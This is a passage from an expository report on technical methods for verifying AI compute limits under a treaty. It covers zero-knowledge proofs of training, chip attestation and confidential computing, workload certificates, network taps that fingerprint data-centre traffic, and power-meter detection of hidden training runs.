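Replay requires a person or machine to handle the developer's secrets. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this, because it lets anyone check that a computation was done correctly without learning the private numbers involved.

A test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1979 helps to explain how checking a computation can be cheaper than repeating it. Training consists mostly of multiplying matrices, which are large tables of numbers. Suppose the prover states that C = A × B, where each matrix has *n* rows and *n* columns. Computing the product in the ordinary way takes about *n*³ multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a random list of *n* numbers, *r*, and test whether

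A × (B × *r*) = C × *r*

which takes about 3*n*². If C is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ. When *n* is 16,384, as in parts of Llama 3.1 405B, the test needs about 5,500 times fewer multiplications.

Freivalds's test requires the verifier to see the matrices, so zero-knowledge systems combine related tests with commitments. The prover commits to every number in the computation, receives random challenges, and shows that the numbers satisfy the required equations without disclosing the numbers. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that checking a finished proof takes milliseconds to seconds.

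Producing the proof takes the most computing resources, because the prover has to account for every intermediate result. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. Most systems also replace the chip's fast, rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic on whole numbers, because rounding interferes with tests like Freivalds's. They therefore prove a slightly different computation from the one the chip performed.

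Zero-knowledge proofs of training have improved quickly. *zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first such proof for deep learning, covering models with up to tens of millions of weights. Xia and colleagues report that systems can now prove a fine-tuning step on models with 3 to 13 billion weights in two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. This fine-tuning changes only a small set of weights added to the model. No system has yet proved full training at that scale.

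Measured overheads for inference vary widely. In one small test in 2026, proving that a tiny model had produced a particular token took over a million times as long as running the model. That test covered the chip's exact rounded arithmetic, and a version using whole numbers was about ten times faster. Xia and colleagues, however, list a commercial system, Attestable, that handles 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on a single H100.

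Even a million-fold overhead might be tolerable for inference, because the verifier needs proofs for very few of the enormous number of tokens a data centre produces. Proving one token in a billion would add about 0.1 per cent to the computing. Training has far fewer steps, each far larger, so at the same overhead, proving just one step of a 100,000-step run would take ten times as much computing as the whole run.

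### A blueprint for frontier training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that zero-knowledge checks of frontier training could add only 2 to 10 per cent to its cost, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run on a model like Llama 3.1 405B. This estimate is compatible with the million-fold overhead because the developer would record the whole run but prove only small samples of it. Most of the extra cost would come from deterministic software.

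The developer would first commit to its data, its starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. The verifier would pick some of the data at random, and the developer would prove one complete training step on it, to show that the description matches what its chips do. During the run, the chips would hash six sets of intermediate results in every layer at every step. Network taps would hash the traffic between servers, to give the verifier a record that the developer had not produced.

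The verifier could then challenge any step. The developer would run that step again and prove that randomly chosen results were correct. With 4,605 samples from a matrix, the chance of missing an error that affects 1 per cent of its entries is about 10⁻²⁰. Each proof could also carry a running total of the operations used and would fail if the total passed a limit the developer declared in advance. The verifier could therefore confirm that a run had stayed below a compute ceiling without seeing the model.

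Even with sampling, proving one complete step would occupy 1,024 GPUs for about seven hours and cost around $14,000, compared with $1,000 for an average step of the run itself. The blueprint therefore includes only ten such proofs, plus thousands of cheaper ones that each cover a small part of a step. All the proofs together would cost about $326,000, or a third of 1 per cent of the training budget.

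*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that zero-knowledge proofs of training usually hide the data and the model but reveal the training method, which is often a trade secret. The blueprint would improve on earlier work by keeping the method private. The verifier would see only a hash of the method and could infer little more than the model's approximate size and number of layers.

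Most of this is still a design. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the cost of determinism on a much smaller model and estimated most of the rest. They list thirteen open problems and single out three:

- Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation that finds the gradients, for a full language model in the arithmetic that chips really use. The first target is a model with just one million weights, and if it proves impossible, the whole protocol will need a new design.
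- The part of that calculation that handles attention, the mechanism by which a model relates different words to each other, runs 23 to 82 per cent slower when it is deterministic. The goal is less than 5 per cent.
- Engineers need a standard way to match the data on a network cable with the numbers in the developer's records. Current software arranges the data differently depending on its settings.

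The blueprint also covers only the pretraining of models that use all their weights for every token. It does not yet cover reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centres, or models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use a small fraction of their weights for each token. These gaps are serious because reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent progress in capability. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months if work on all these problems is coordinated. Governments that wanted to verify a limit sooner would have to rely on replay.

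### Runs that the developer did not declare

Both replay and zero-knowledge proofs start from a transcript that the developer supplies, so they cannot rule out undeclared runs. The company with 20,000 chips could prove every detail of its declared training run in March and still have carried out a forbidden run during its unexplained chip-hours or on a second cluster, because the forbidden run would not change that transcript.

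A correct transcript can also be incomplete. It shows which data the developer used but not how that data was produced, so it would not reveal that an undeclared model had written the training text. Similarly, unless the starting weights are fresh random numbers or come from a model the verifier has already checked, part of the model's training took place outside the transcript.

Verified transcripts help the verifier search for undeclared work because they show how many operations the declared runs needed. The verifier can subtract that number from the number of operations the chips could have performed in the same period. But Baker and colleagues note that chips run at anything from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent of their full speed, depending on the task and the software, so the verifier cannot tell from the number of operations alone how many chip-hours the declared runs took.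 To find out what else the chips were doing, the verifier needs evidence from the chips themselves or from devices installed around them.

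## Checks built into the chip or sealed around it

Every instruction in a training run passes through an AI chip, so the chip is the most direct source of evidence about its own use. An on-chip mechanism would have the chip log its work and sign the log. Because the prover owns the chip, the verifier can rely on the log only if the prover cannot secretly change the software that writes it, copy the key that signs it, or withhold part of the log.

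### Secure boot and attestation

Secure boot controls which software a chip will start. The chip first runs a small program that the factory stored in read-only memory. That program checks the digital signature on the next piece of software and starts it only if an approved party has signed it. Each piece then checks the one after it until the whole system is running. This system software controls every program that users run, so it can record what those programs do.

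The approved party is normally the chip's manufacturer. If the verifier doesn't trust the manufacturer, Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to revoke the manufacturer's key and let the verifier approve software instead.

The chip also needs a private key that its owner cannot read or replace, at least not without leaving traces. To produce an attestation, the chip hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash together with a random number the verifier has just sent. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved software. The random number shows the attestation is new. The verifier knows the key belongs to a genuine chip because the manufacturer has vouched for it through a chain of signatures, which *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) traces back to the manufacturer's own key.

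An attestation does not prove that the chip kept running the same software afterward. Many chips let their owners turn secure boot off. Baker and colleagues suggest removing that option with a software update, although manufacturers who tried this in the past left flaws that others exploited. A chip could also contain a counter that goes up with every clock cycle spent without approved software and can never go down. An inspector could read the counter months later to see whether the chip had ever run anything else.

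### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is working on it. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment, or enclave. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this lets one company run the chip, another secure it, and a third control the data. For instance, a hospital could rent a cloud provider's computer to analyse patient records without letting the provider read them. On Nvidia's recent systems, the GPU starts in a confidential mode, encrypts its connection to the server's main processor, and releases the session keys only after the attestations pass their checks.

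Under a treaty, the same feature could let two rivals test a model together. Both sides first examine the test program. The verifier then supplies its secret test questions and the developer supplies its secret model, both in encrypted form. The program runs the model on the questions and releases only "pass" or "fail", with a signature identifying the program that produced the result. The verifier never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it cannot prepare the model for them. The British pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined used hardware of this kind.

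### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues combine these features into what they call hardware-backed workload certificates, in which chips sign a record of how they produced each result. The process would go roughly as follows:

1. The developer loads a job, labels it as training or inference, and specifies which parts of memory will hold the weights and the data.
2. The system software checks these labels against the code and against what happens as the job runs. In training, for example, the chips repeatedly combine their results to update the weights.
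3. The software tests whether the job obeys the rule, or saves a log so that a trusted cluster can test it later.
4. The chips sign a certificate linking the result to the code, data and starting weights that produced it.

The final weights in one certificate could be the starting weights in the next, so a verifier could follow a model from its random initial weights to the version that customers use. A limited open-source version of such certificates has existed since 2023. But nobody has fully solved the second step, because the chip stores both weights and data as numbers, and the software has to identify them correctly even if the developer has disguised them.

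Certificates can also be authentic but incomplete. The company with 20,000 chips might present valid certificates for 12 million chip-hours of permitted work in March and delete the ones for a forbidden run. Baker and colleagues describe several ways to expose the gap:

- **A permanent count.** Each chip stores the number of certificates it has issued. If a chip's signed count is 412 and the company presents 411, one is missing.
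- **Continuous memory.** Each chip keeps its certificates in memory and shows that it has never lost power, for example by returning a password that the verifier gave it at startup.
- **Adding up the time.** Each certificate includes the chip-hours that the job used. For March, the certificates and any proven idle time must add up to 14.9 million.
- **Receipts.** Chips slow down unless the verifier regularly confirms that it has received their certificates.

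If the chip's clock is reliable, adding up the time would let a certificate record directly how long a job took, which replay does not show. All four methods require every chip in a cluster to take part, so each chip would have to confirm that the others were running the approved software before working with them.

If the security holds, a certificate is the most precise way to check a declaration, because it identifies the code and data, while a power meter shows only that a chip was busy. There may also be commercial demand for this kind of verification before any treaty exists. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that developers want to make credible claims about their models without exposing their methods, and that data-centre operators want to prove they keep customers' work confidential.

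However, certificates cannot reveal an undeclared cluster, because its owner would never present them. The verifier would still need an inventory of chips, unless the chips required a licence to run. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) proposes such licensing for some future situations.

### What current chips protect against

Nvidia, Huawei, Google and Graphcore have all built or announced some form of confidential computing, but early versions left important gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that Nvidia's H100 encrypts data on its way to and from the server's main processor, but not in the GPU's own memory or on the direct links between GPUs. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both. This is a substantial improvement because large training runs depend on the links between GPUs.

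Attestation still does not cover everything a verifier would want to know. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) examined a Blackwell server that can divide its GPUs into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight. A customer can verify that the main processor and the GPUs are in the right mode, but the attestation does not yet include the software that manages the links between GPUs, its settings, or the tables that determine where data goes. A cloud customer may accept this gap, but a treaty verifier would want to know which chips could work together, because that affects how large a model they could train.

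The more basic problem is that confidential computing was meant for a different situation. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that current designs assume that the manufacturer is honest and that people with physical access to the machine will not attack it. Neither assumption is safe under a treaty, because the prover would keep the chips in its own buildings for years and its government might have influence over the manufacturer.

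In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that someone with physical access and cheap equipment could extract secret keys from the confidential computing systems of Intel and AMD processors. This could also undermine Nvidia's confidential computing. Intel (2025) responded that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its product's protections. SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

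This is a defensible position for a company selling to cloud customers, who can choose a data centre with good guards. Under a treaty, however, the guards would work for the party under suspicion, so the verifier would need its own cameras, seals or inspectors around the chips. Much of the appeal of on-chip verification is that it might reduce the need for these.

### Six obstacles

Baker and colleagues identify physical access as one of six obstacles. They interviewed 18 experts, including hardware security specialists, and concluded that the security features in current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely to withstand a determined state.

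| Obstacle | Evidence | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed track record | Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that came to light in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related features | Sustained effort, which has made current iPhones much harder to break into |
| Little outside testing | Intel's own staff found all 21 of its hardware vulnerabilities that year, and Nvidia had no programme to reward outsiders for reporting flaws | Paying leading security laboratories to attack the chips |
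| Speed comes before security | An expert called it "very difficult" to persuade manufacturers to give up performance | A separate part of the chip used only for security, which Nvidia's leading chips lack |
| Suppliers the verifier doesn't trust | A rival country's companies may have designed or made the chip | Disclosing the design and checking finished chips against it |
| Chips in the prover's possession | The prover controls the building and the network | Cameras, seals and inspections |
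| Flaws that nobody can repair | Engineers can update some of the chip's software, but usually not its circuits | Replacing the chips |

The number of vulnerabilities is ambiguous evidence, since a company that searches harder will find more. The lack of outside testing is more worrying, because even a clean record would then prove little. One hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that whenever researchers had got hold of a hardware security module, a component built specifically to protect keys, they had broken it. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop defeated an Intel security component that had a high official certification.

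Replacing flawed chips would be expensive. By one estimate, Nvidia shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing that many H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. At the same price, replacing the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips would cost about $600 billion. Governments could instead wait for operators to buy new chips on their usual schedule. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that enough of the new chips would be in use four years after that. If work began now, enough would be in use between 2032 and 2034.

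The mathematics of the signatures could also be flawed. If someone learned to forge them, an attestation would no longer prove anything about a chip's software, so it is safer to make the signature method replaceable. Ansari describes a proposed design that would build the signature-checking circuits and the public keys permanently into each chip. This protects them from tampering, but engineers could not update the algorithm if someone broke it.

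### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

A verifier worries that the prover has tampered with its chips, and the prover worries that the other side has put something in them. A dispute in 2025 showed how hard it is to settle the prover's concern.

In July of that year, the Trump administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales to China of the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export restrictions. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia to explain what the regulator called "backdoor safety risks" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a device.

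According to China Daily (2025), the regulator gave two grounds: American experts, whom it did not name, had said that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was mature, and some members of Congress wanted exported chips to have tracking features. These grounds are evidence that someone could build such a chip, but not that Nvidia had done so.

Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor and argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that nobody should build one. Its main example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to provide strong encryption while keeping its own access to the encrypted data. Researchers found fundamental flaws in it, and users lost confidence. Nvidia says a built-in kill switch would likewise be a permanent weakness that hackers could exploit. It supports monitoring tools only when they are optional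 and the user controls them.

Much of this argument is about secret controls, whereas a treaty mechanism would be public, and workload certificates don't require a kill switch. But Nvidia's objection to hardware features "beyond user control" applies directly to the certificates, because a developer that could turn them off could train whatever it liked. A government that wanted on-chip verification would have to persuade chip companies to accept a kind of feature that Nvidia, the largest of them, has publicly campaigned against.

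Nvidia may be less firm in private about whether such features are possible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026) relays Bill Foster's account of the company's private assurances about chip tracking. His account suggests that the Chinese regulator was right that the technology is within reach. If the account is accurate, Beijing cannot rule out a hidden tracker as too difficult to make.

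American officials would have the same problem with Chinese chips. If a Huawei chip signed a certificate, they would have to consider whether Huawei had left a way to produce false ones. Before both countries could accept a chip, the prover would have to check it for ways to spy through it or disable it, and the verifier would have to check it for ways to make it sign false certificates.

### How far anyone can verify a chip

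Neither examination is easy on a finished chip. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) had to piece together how Nvidia's confidential computing works because the system is proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. They tested whether data stayed protected as it moved between the main processor and the GPU, and reported their security findings to Nvidia. Such work can find flaws but cannot show that none remain.

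Testing the hardware from outside has similar limits. Engineers can simulate a design before production and inspect any signal inside it. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) explains that they lose this access once the chip is made, which makes checking it extremely difficult. The report mostly covers ordinary mistakes, and a deliberate change by a skilled opponent would be harder to find.

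Inspectors can also take a chip apart to check it against its design. They remove the layers one at a time and scan each with an electron microscope, as semiconductor companies already do to investigate faults and patent disputes. This is slow because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers, but Baker and colleagues suggest using a separate copy of the chip for each layer and scanning them all at once. With H100s at $30,000 each, one complete scan would destroy $3 million worth of chips, and inspectors would need several scans to remove noise. They could save money by scanning only the part of the chip that handles security.

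A scan shows whether the chip matches the disclosed design. If the designer is also under suspicion, experts have to establish that the design itself contains no backdoor. They cannot simply regenerate the layout from the designer's source files and compare it with the disclosed one, because the software can use 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores for one design and may not give the same result twice. Inspectors would also have to read the startup program out of the chip's memory, since a tampered version could hide the changes made to it.

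Software is easier to check. A hypervisor, the program that keeps different users' work separate on one computer, can have as few as tens of thousands of lines of code. The Linux operating system has millions, and researchers found more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in it within a few years. One expert told Baker and colleagues that a hypervisor this small would be suitable even for very high stakes after extensive auditing. Mathematicians and engineers might also be able to prove that it does what it should, and Baker and colleagues expect progress in AI to make such proofs cheaper.

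In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) reviewed the available methods for checking chips from design to manufacture and found that none is sufficient by itself. They recommend combining several methods and concentrating on the chips for which a successful attack would do the most damage. Neutral third parties would carry out the checks, and companies would share manufacturing data in ways that protect their secrets. They aim to make trust in hardware measurable, a more modest goal than certainty and probably a more realistic one.

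In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) draw a more radical conclusion from the same review. They emphasise that nobody can patch the supply-chain attacks described in the review once the chips are in use. Their own system uses network taps so that the two sides don't need a processor they both trust.

### Guards beside the chip

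Putting a small security device next to the AI chip and sealing the two together is a middle option between trusting the chip and monitoring a whole data centre from outside. The best-known proposal is FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). Ansari compares it with two designs that would count operations inside the chip itself.

| Design | Where the check sits | Main advantage | Main weakness |
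|---|---|---|---|
| Existing performance counters | Inside current chips such as the H100 | Already built | Made for finding faults, not for resisting tampering |
| Many small security blocks | Throughout the AI chip | No single block is critical | No sealed boundary protects them |
| FlexHEG | A separate processor beside the AI chip, in a sealed enclosure | Easier to protect physically | If it fails, the whole check fails |

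The security blocks would take up very little space. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use at most 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. But they would have to be part of the chip from the start, which means convincing Nvidia or its competitors to redesign their products.

FlexHEG's separate device, the guarantee processor, would monitor all instructions and data entering and leaving the AI chip, and could keep a running total of operations without counting any twice. The AI chip could remain a fast commercial product, while security experts concentrated on a much simpler processor, ideally with a published design. Ansari notes that nobody has yet addressed how much this monitoring would slow the AI chip. That could be a serious problem, because links between AI chips can carry terabytes of data per second.

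Both sides would have to trust the guarantee processor, because the developer would be letting it see everything and the verifier would be relying on its count. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how they might come to trust it. Companies would first adopt the design for their own security, and governments might then require it for certain uses. If rival countries later wanted an agreement, they would share the design documents and source code, and experts from each side would question every decision the other had made. They would investigate anything suspicious and correct any flaws before the next generation was built. This review would be much easier with a small open design than with a complete Nvidia GPU, although the manufactured devices would still need the physical checks described above.

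Another proposal, which Cankaya and colleagues mention, is a small extra chip attached to the AI chip's memory that would watch the data moving in and out. They also cite TamperSec, a project to protect AI hardware with tamper-proof enclosures. Baker and colleagues would consider sealing whole servers.

Very little of this exists yet. Ansari reports that the on-chip counting a treaty would need has no working prototype, and considers FlexHEG to be at a similarly early stage. Funding has been small compared with the task. FlexHEG research received $4.1 million in grants in 2024, and funders announced another $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms in general in 2025. Replacing 4 million chips would cost several thousand times as much.

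An enclosure that only had to reveal tampering would be easier to engineer than one that had to prevent it. Ansari argues that revealing tampering is the right standard for a treaty and compares it to the work of nuclear inspectors. Inspectors would check a random sample of seals, using the same formula as for missing chips. To complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP within March, the company with 20,000 chips would need about 940. If each chip had its own enclosure and the company had opened all 940, checking 63 seals would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding a broken one. If the company spread the run over a year, it would need only about 80 chips, and inspectors would have to check about 750 seals.

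A broken seal is useful only if someone finds it in time, and monthly inspections would be too infrequent at a site with a breakout time of seven hours. A tamper-proof enclosure would disable the chip as soon as anyone opened it. But it could destroy expensive equipment if triggered by accident, and the prover would have to be sure that no foreign government could trigger it remotely, as the Chinese regulator suspected was possible with the H20.

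## Watching from outside the chip: network taps, replay and power sensors

A separate device avoids many of these problems because the verifier no longer has to trust the AI chip. Inspectors can attach the device to a cable in an existing data centre, and a device with only one job can be simple enough for specialists from both countries to examine completely.

Cankaya and colleagues suggest building such devices from field-programmable gate arrays, chips whose circuits the buyer configures after manufacture. A saboteur in the factory would struggle to plant a useful flaw without knowing what circuit the chip would contain. Military networks and stock exchanges already depend on network equipment built from these chips. The German exchange operator Deutsche Börse uses dozens of such devices to monitor trading.

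### A tap on the cables that leave the site

Cankaya and colleagues designed a Secure Gateway Device that would fingerprint all data entering or leaving a data centre. It sits on the frontend network, just behind the gateway that decrypts incoming traffic, so data normally passes through it unencrypted. Inspectors must separately confirm that the AI chips have no other connection to the outside world.

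Networks carry data in packets, each with a header that contains addresses and other technical details. The device handles outgoing packets in three steps:

1. It overwrites the parts of the header that could carry a hidden message. Some become zeros, and those that must stay unpredictable for security become random numbers.
2. It holds the packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because the gaps between packets can also carry information.
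3. It hashes the contents of the packets in groups and sends only the hashes to the verifier, along a separate optical fibre. The prover keeps the original data in case the verifier asks about it later.

If either side alone chose the random numbers, it could hide a message in them. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The result is unpredictable as long as at least one of the numbers is.

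The prover also has to be sure that the device sends out nothing except hashes. An optical splitter, a passive component with no software to tamper with, divides the light in a fibre into two copies. One copy of each hash goes to the prover, who recomputes it from the original data. The prover also controls a small device that re-times the hashes, so that the verifier's processor cannot send information through their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the prover's device has not changed the hashes.

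Each processor belongs to a party that trusts it, and the other party can check its output, so no processor needs to be trusted by both sides. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a similar design in which the operator receives each signed hash first, recomputes it, and then forwards it to the verifier.

A hash can still reveal the data it covers if it covers too little. A language model has a vocabulary of around 200,000 tokens, so a verifier who received a separate hash for each token could hash the whole vocabulary and find the matching tokens. Cankaya and colleagues recommend covering at least ten tokens with each hash.

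### Cost, storage and what could still leak out

To estimate the storage, Cankaya and colleagues imagine a site with 100,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second. They assume that the site sends every token separately, in about 200 bytes of packaging:

100,000 × 2,000 × 200 bytes = 40 gigabytes per second

In a year this adds up to 1,260 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), which the prover would have to store. The verifier would store 200 petabytes of hashes. Hard drives for the prover's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. These figures are deliberately pessimistic. Sending and hashing tokens in larger groups could reduce them by several orders of magnitude.

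Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. So far it exists only as a design and a software simulation, which handled 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100,000. Other teams have built devices that clean packet headers at that higher speed, so better engineering can probably close the gap.

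A more serious weakness is that the answers themselves can contain hidden information. Because of rounding differences, the verifier has to accept some tokens that do not match its own recomputation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. For 200,000 chips working at full speed, that comes to 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the operator controls every answer. By comparison, faking hardware failures could convey only about one kilobit a day.

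Exact replay would close most of this gap. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) demonstrates it for ordinary inference software, if the operator reports some extra information along with the answers. The verifier could then reject any answer that differed by even a single bit.

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes measuring the hidden capacity directly. The verifier picks an output at random, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. An outcome with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so a token that the permitted computation gave a probability of 93 per cent can hold about 0.1 bits of unexplained information. A token given 50 per cent can hold one bit.

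Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect gateway would leave a large gap, because it stops the results of a hidden workload from leaving the site but does not directly stop the workload. An operator could train a forbidden model inside the site and keep it there until the treaty collapsed, when nobody could prevent the operator from disconnecting the gateway. The gateway therefore protects better against the secret spread of a model than against a sudden breach. Cankaya and colleagues suggest adding taps to the backend network to record the numbers that chips exchange while they compute. They also leave incoming data unrestricted, because prompts and images vary too much to clean in the same way.

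### Replaying a sample of the traffic

The verifier picks some of the hashes at random and asks the prover to account for them. For each one, the prover looks up which prompts and answers it covers. A replay server then runs the declared model on those prompts, packs the answers into packets exactly as before, and hashes the packets. If the new hash matches the original, the declared computation produces the traffic that left the site.

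The size of each group of packets affects how much computation and storage verification needs. Checking a hash that covered a whole month of traffic would mean recomputing the whole month, while hashing each packet separately would make checks quick but require the verifier to store far more hashes. As with training transcripts, checking a small random sample is enough, so the replay server can be much smaller than the data centre.

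What the verifier learns depends on who trusts the server.

| | Server that the verifier trusts | Server that only the prover trusts |
|---|---|---|
| What the verifier can examine | The program, the model and the data | Hashes, sizes and the amount of computing |
| What it can establish | Whether the program is a permitted one | Whether each computation stayed within set limits |
| Main problem | The prover's secrets could leak | A disguised program would look the same |

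Reading the program may not reveal training, because a developer could write training code that looks like something else. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, rules out any method that always correctly determines what a program does. A treaty could avoid this problem by approving a short list of inference programs and models and treating everything else as a violation. The verifier would then only have to confirm that the program was on the list.

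*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes using both kinds of server. Each side would supply hardware that it trusts, and they would compare the results under controlled conditions. This protects each side against the other's hardware, though the verifier's machine could still leak the prover's information. Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually offer the same assurance without that risk.

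### Ruling out training by the size of each computation

A verifier that can't read the program needs some measurable difference between inference and training. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* (Reuter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a property called compartmentalisation. A workload has this property if its traffic can be divided into input-output pairs in which the input and output are each below a certain size and the output can be produced from the input with a limited amount of computing. The model and the inference code stay fixed, and the prover commits to them beforehand.

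Ordinary inference fits this description. The answer to a prompt depends on the fixed model and that prompt, and hardly at all on the millions of other prompts the site handled that day. In training, each step depends on all the steps before it, so the final weights depend on the entire dataset.

Some rough arithmetic shows how large the difference is. It assumes two bytes per token and a model with a trillion weights.

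| Computation | Data needed besides the fixed model and code | Compared with the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| An answer that draws on a million tokens | 2 megabytes | 1 |
| The final weights after training on a trillion tokens | 2 terabytes | 1 million times |
| A single training step | 10 to 20 terabytes | 5 to 10 million times |

A trillion tokens is a small dataset by current standards; DeepSeek-V3 trained on almost 15 times as many. Dividing the training run into single steps does not help the developer, because each step starts from the current weights and the running averages of past gradients. These change constantly, so they cannot be part of the fixed model, and for a trillion weights they take up 10 to 20 terabytes. Better compression would help the developer only if it reduced that figure by a factor of millions.

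Reuter and colleagues argue that no data centre could pass their checks during a frontier training run, even with a training algorithm designed to pass them. If they are right, the verifier could rule out such a run without seeing the model, the code or any customer's data, which would be a major advance on the other methods in this section.

Someone still has to choose the limits, which must leave room for long documents, video and AI agents that work for days. The rules must also specify who divides the traffic into pairs, because the check weakens as the prover gets more freedom to choose them. The argument concerns frontier training, so smaller runs could still fit within the limits. It also applies only to the monitored site, and answers produced there could become training data elsewhere. A site allowed to train smaller models would fail the test, so the method suits inference-only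 data centres.

### Adding up the computing

At sites where some training is legal, the verifier has to find out how much computing took place. One way is compute accounting, which requires the developer's verified workloads to add up to the full capacity of its data centres, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains. Baker and colleagues point out that if the accounts are complete, they also limit faking, because a developer can use no more computing to fake the record of a training run than the declared run would have needed.

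But chips rarely work at full capacity, so the accounts will not balance without an independent measure of how hard they worked. Electricity is an obvious candidate, because every operation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, investigated how much a power meter could reveal about an operator who was trying to hide something. They divide the energy into three parts:

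measured energy = energy of declared work + energy of hidden work + overhead

The meter measures only total energy use. If the verifier knew exactly how much energy the declared work and the overhead required, it could subtract that from the total to find any hidden work. But the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. On an Nvidia A100, it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), a factor of about 25. A small number of high-energy operations can therefore use as much electricity as a large number of low-energy ones.

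Checking the number format narrows the range a lot. For 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in AI, Kimpson and colleagues measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. The cheapest hidden operation they measured added 0.51 picojoules. If the declared work uses 42 per cent of the chip's capacity, the largest amount of hidden work that fits the meter reading, as a share of capacity, is:

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

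The 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the overhead. The total can exceed 1 because capacity is measured for 16-bit arithmetic, and the chip can do simpler arithmetic twice as fast. In this worst case, the meter reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's capacity in the declared format.

The 116 per cent figure is a theoretical maximum that assumes several conditions favour the operator at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41 per cent of capacity. The worst case for this chip therefore lies between 41 and 116 per cent, and even 41 per cent is far too high for a meter to be much use by itself.

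The verifier can do better with more information. The table shows how the theoretical maximum falls as each row adds a condition to those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Hidden work it cannot exclude (share of capacity) |
|---|---|
| Total energy and the number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy that the declared work needs, from running it again under the same conditions | 34% |
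| Hidden work needs at least as much energy per operation as two AI workloads that the researchers measured | 7.1% |
| The chip was in use the whole time, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 5.9% |

The second row is the hardest to achieve. The verifier has to know the chip's clock speed to repeat the work under the same conditions, but no deployable method can measure it from outside. Without that measurement, the maximum stays at about 100 per cent. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that an antenna beside the rack might pick up the clock speed.

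The third row is an assumption about the operator. It is plausible because the operations that use the least energy are multiplications by zero, which do no useful work, but two workloads are a small sample. All the measurements came from the built-in energy counter of one type of GPU. A real verifier would need an external meter, which would also pick up cooling and power conversion, adding uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues have not worked out the equivalent limit for a building full of chips.

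### Recognising training by its rhythm

The pattern of power use over time distinguishes training from inference better than the total does. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange gradients in unison, about once a second, and their power use drops by around 30 per cent during each exchange. Inference has no regular rhythm, because prompts arrive at different times and the mix of work keeps changing.

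Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on the power supply to a whole facility could detect this rhythm. The main difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. An overheating chip or a congested cable can slow every step, sometimes for hours, so a detector tuned to one frequency soon loses the signal.

They solved this with a method that researchers also use to track submarines by sonar and to search for gravitational waves. The software divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then searches for the path through the frames with the highest score:

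score = average strength along the path − penalty for changes in frequency
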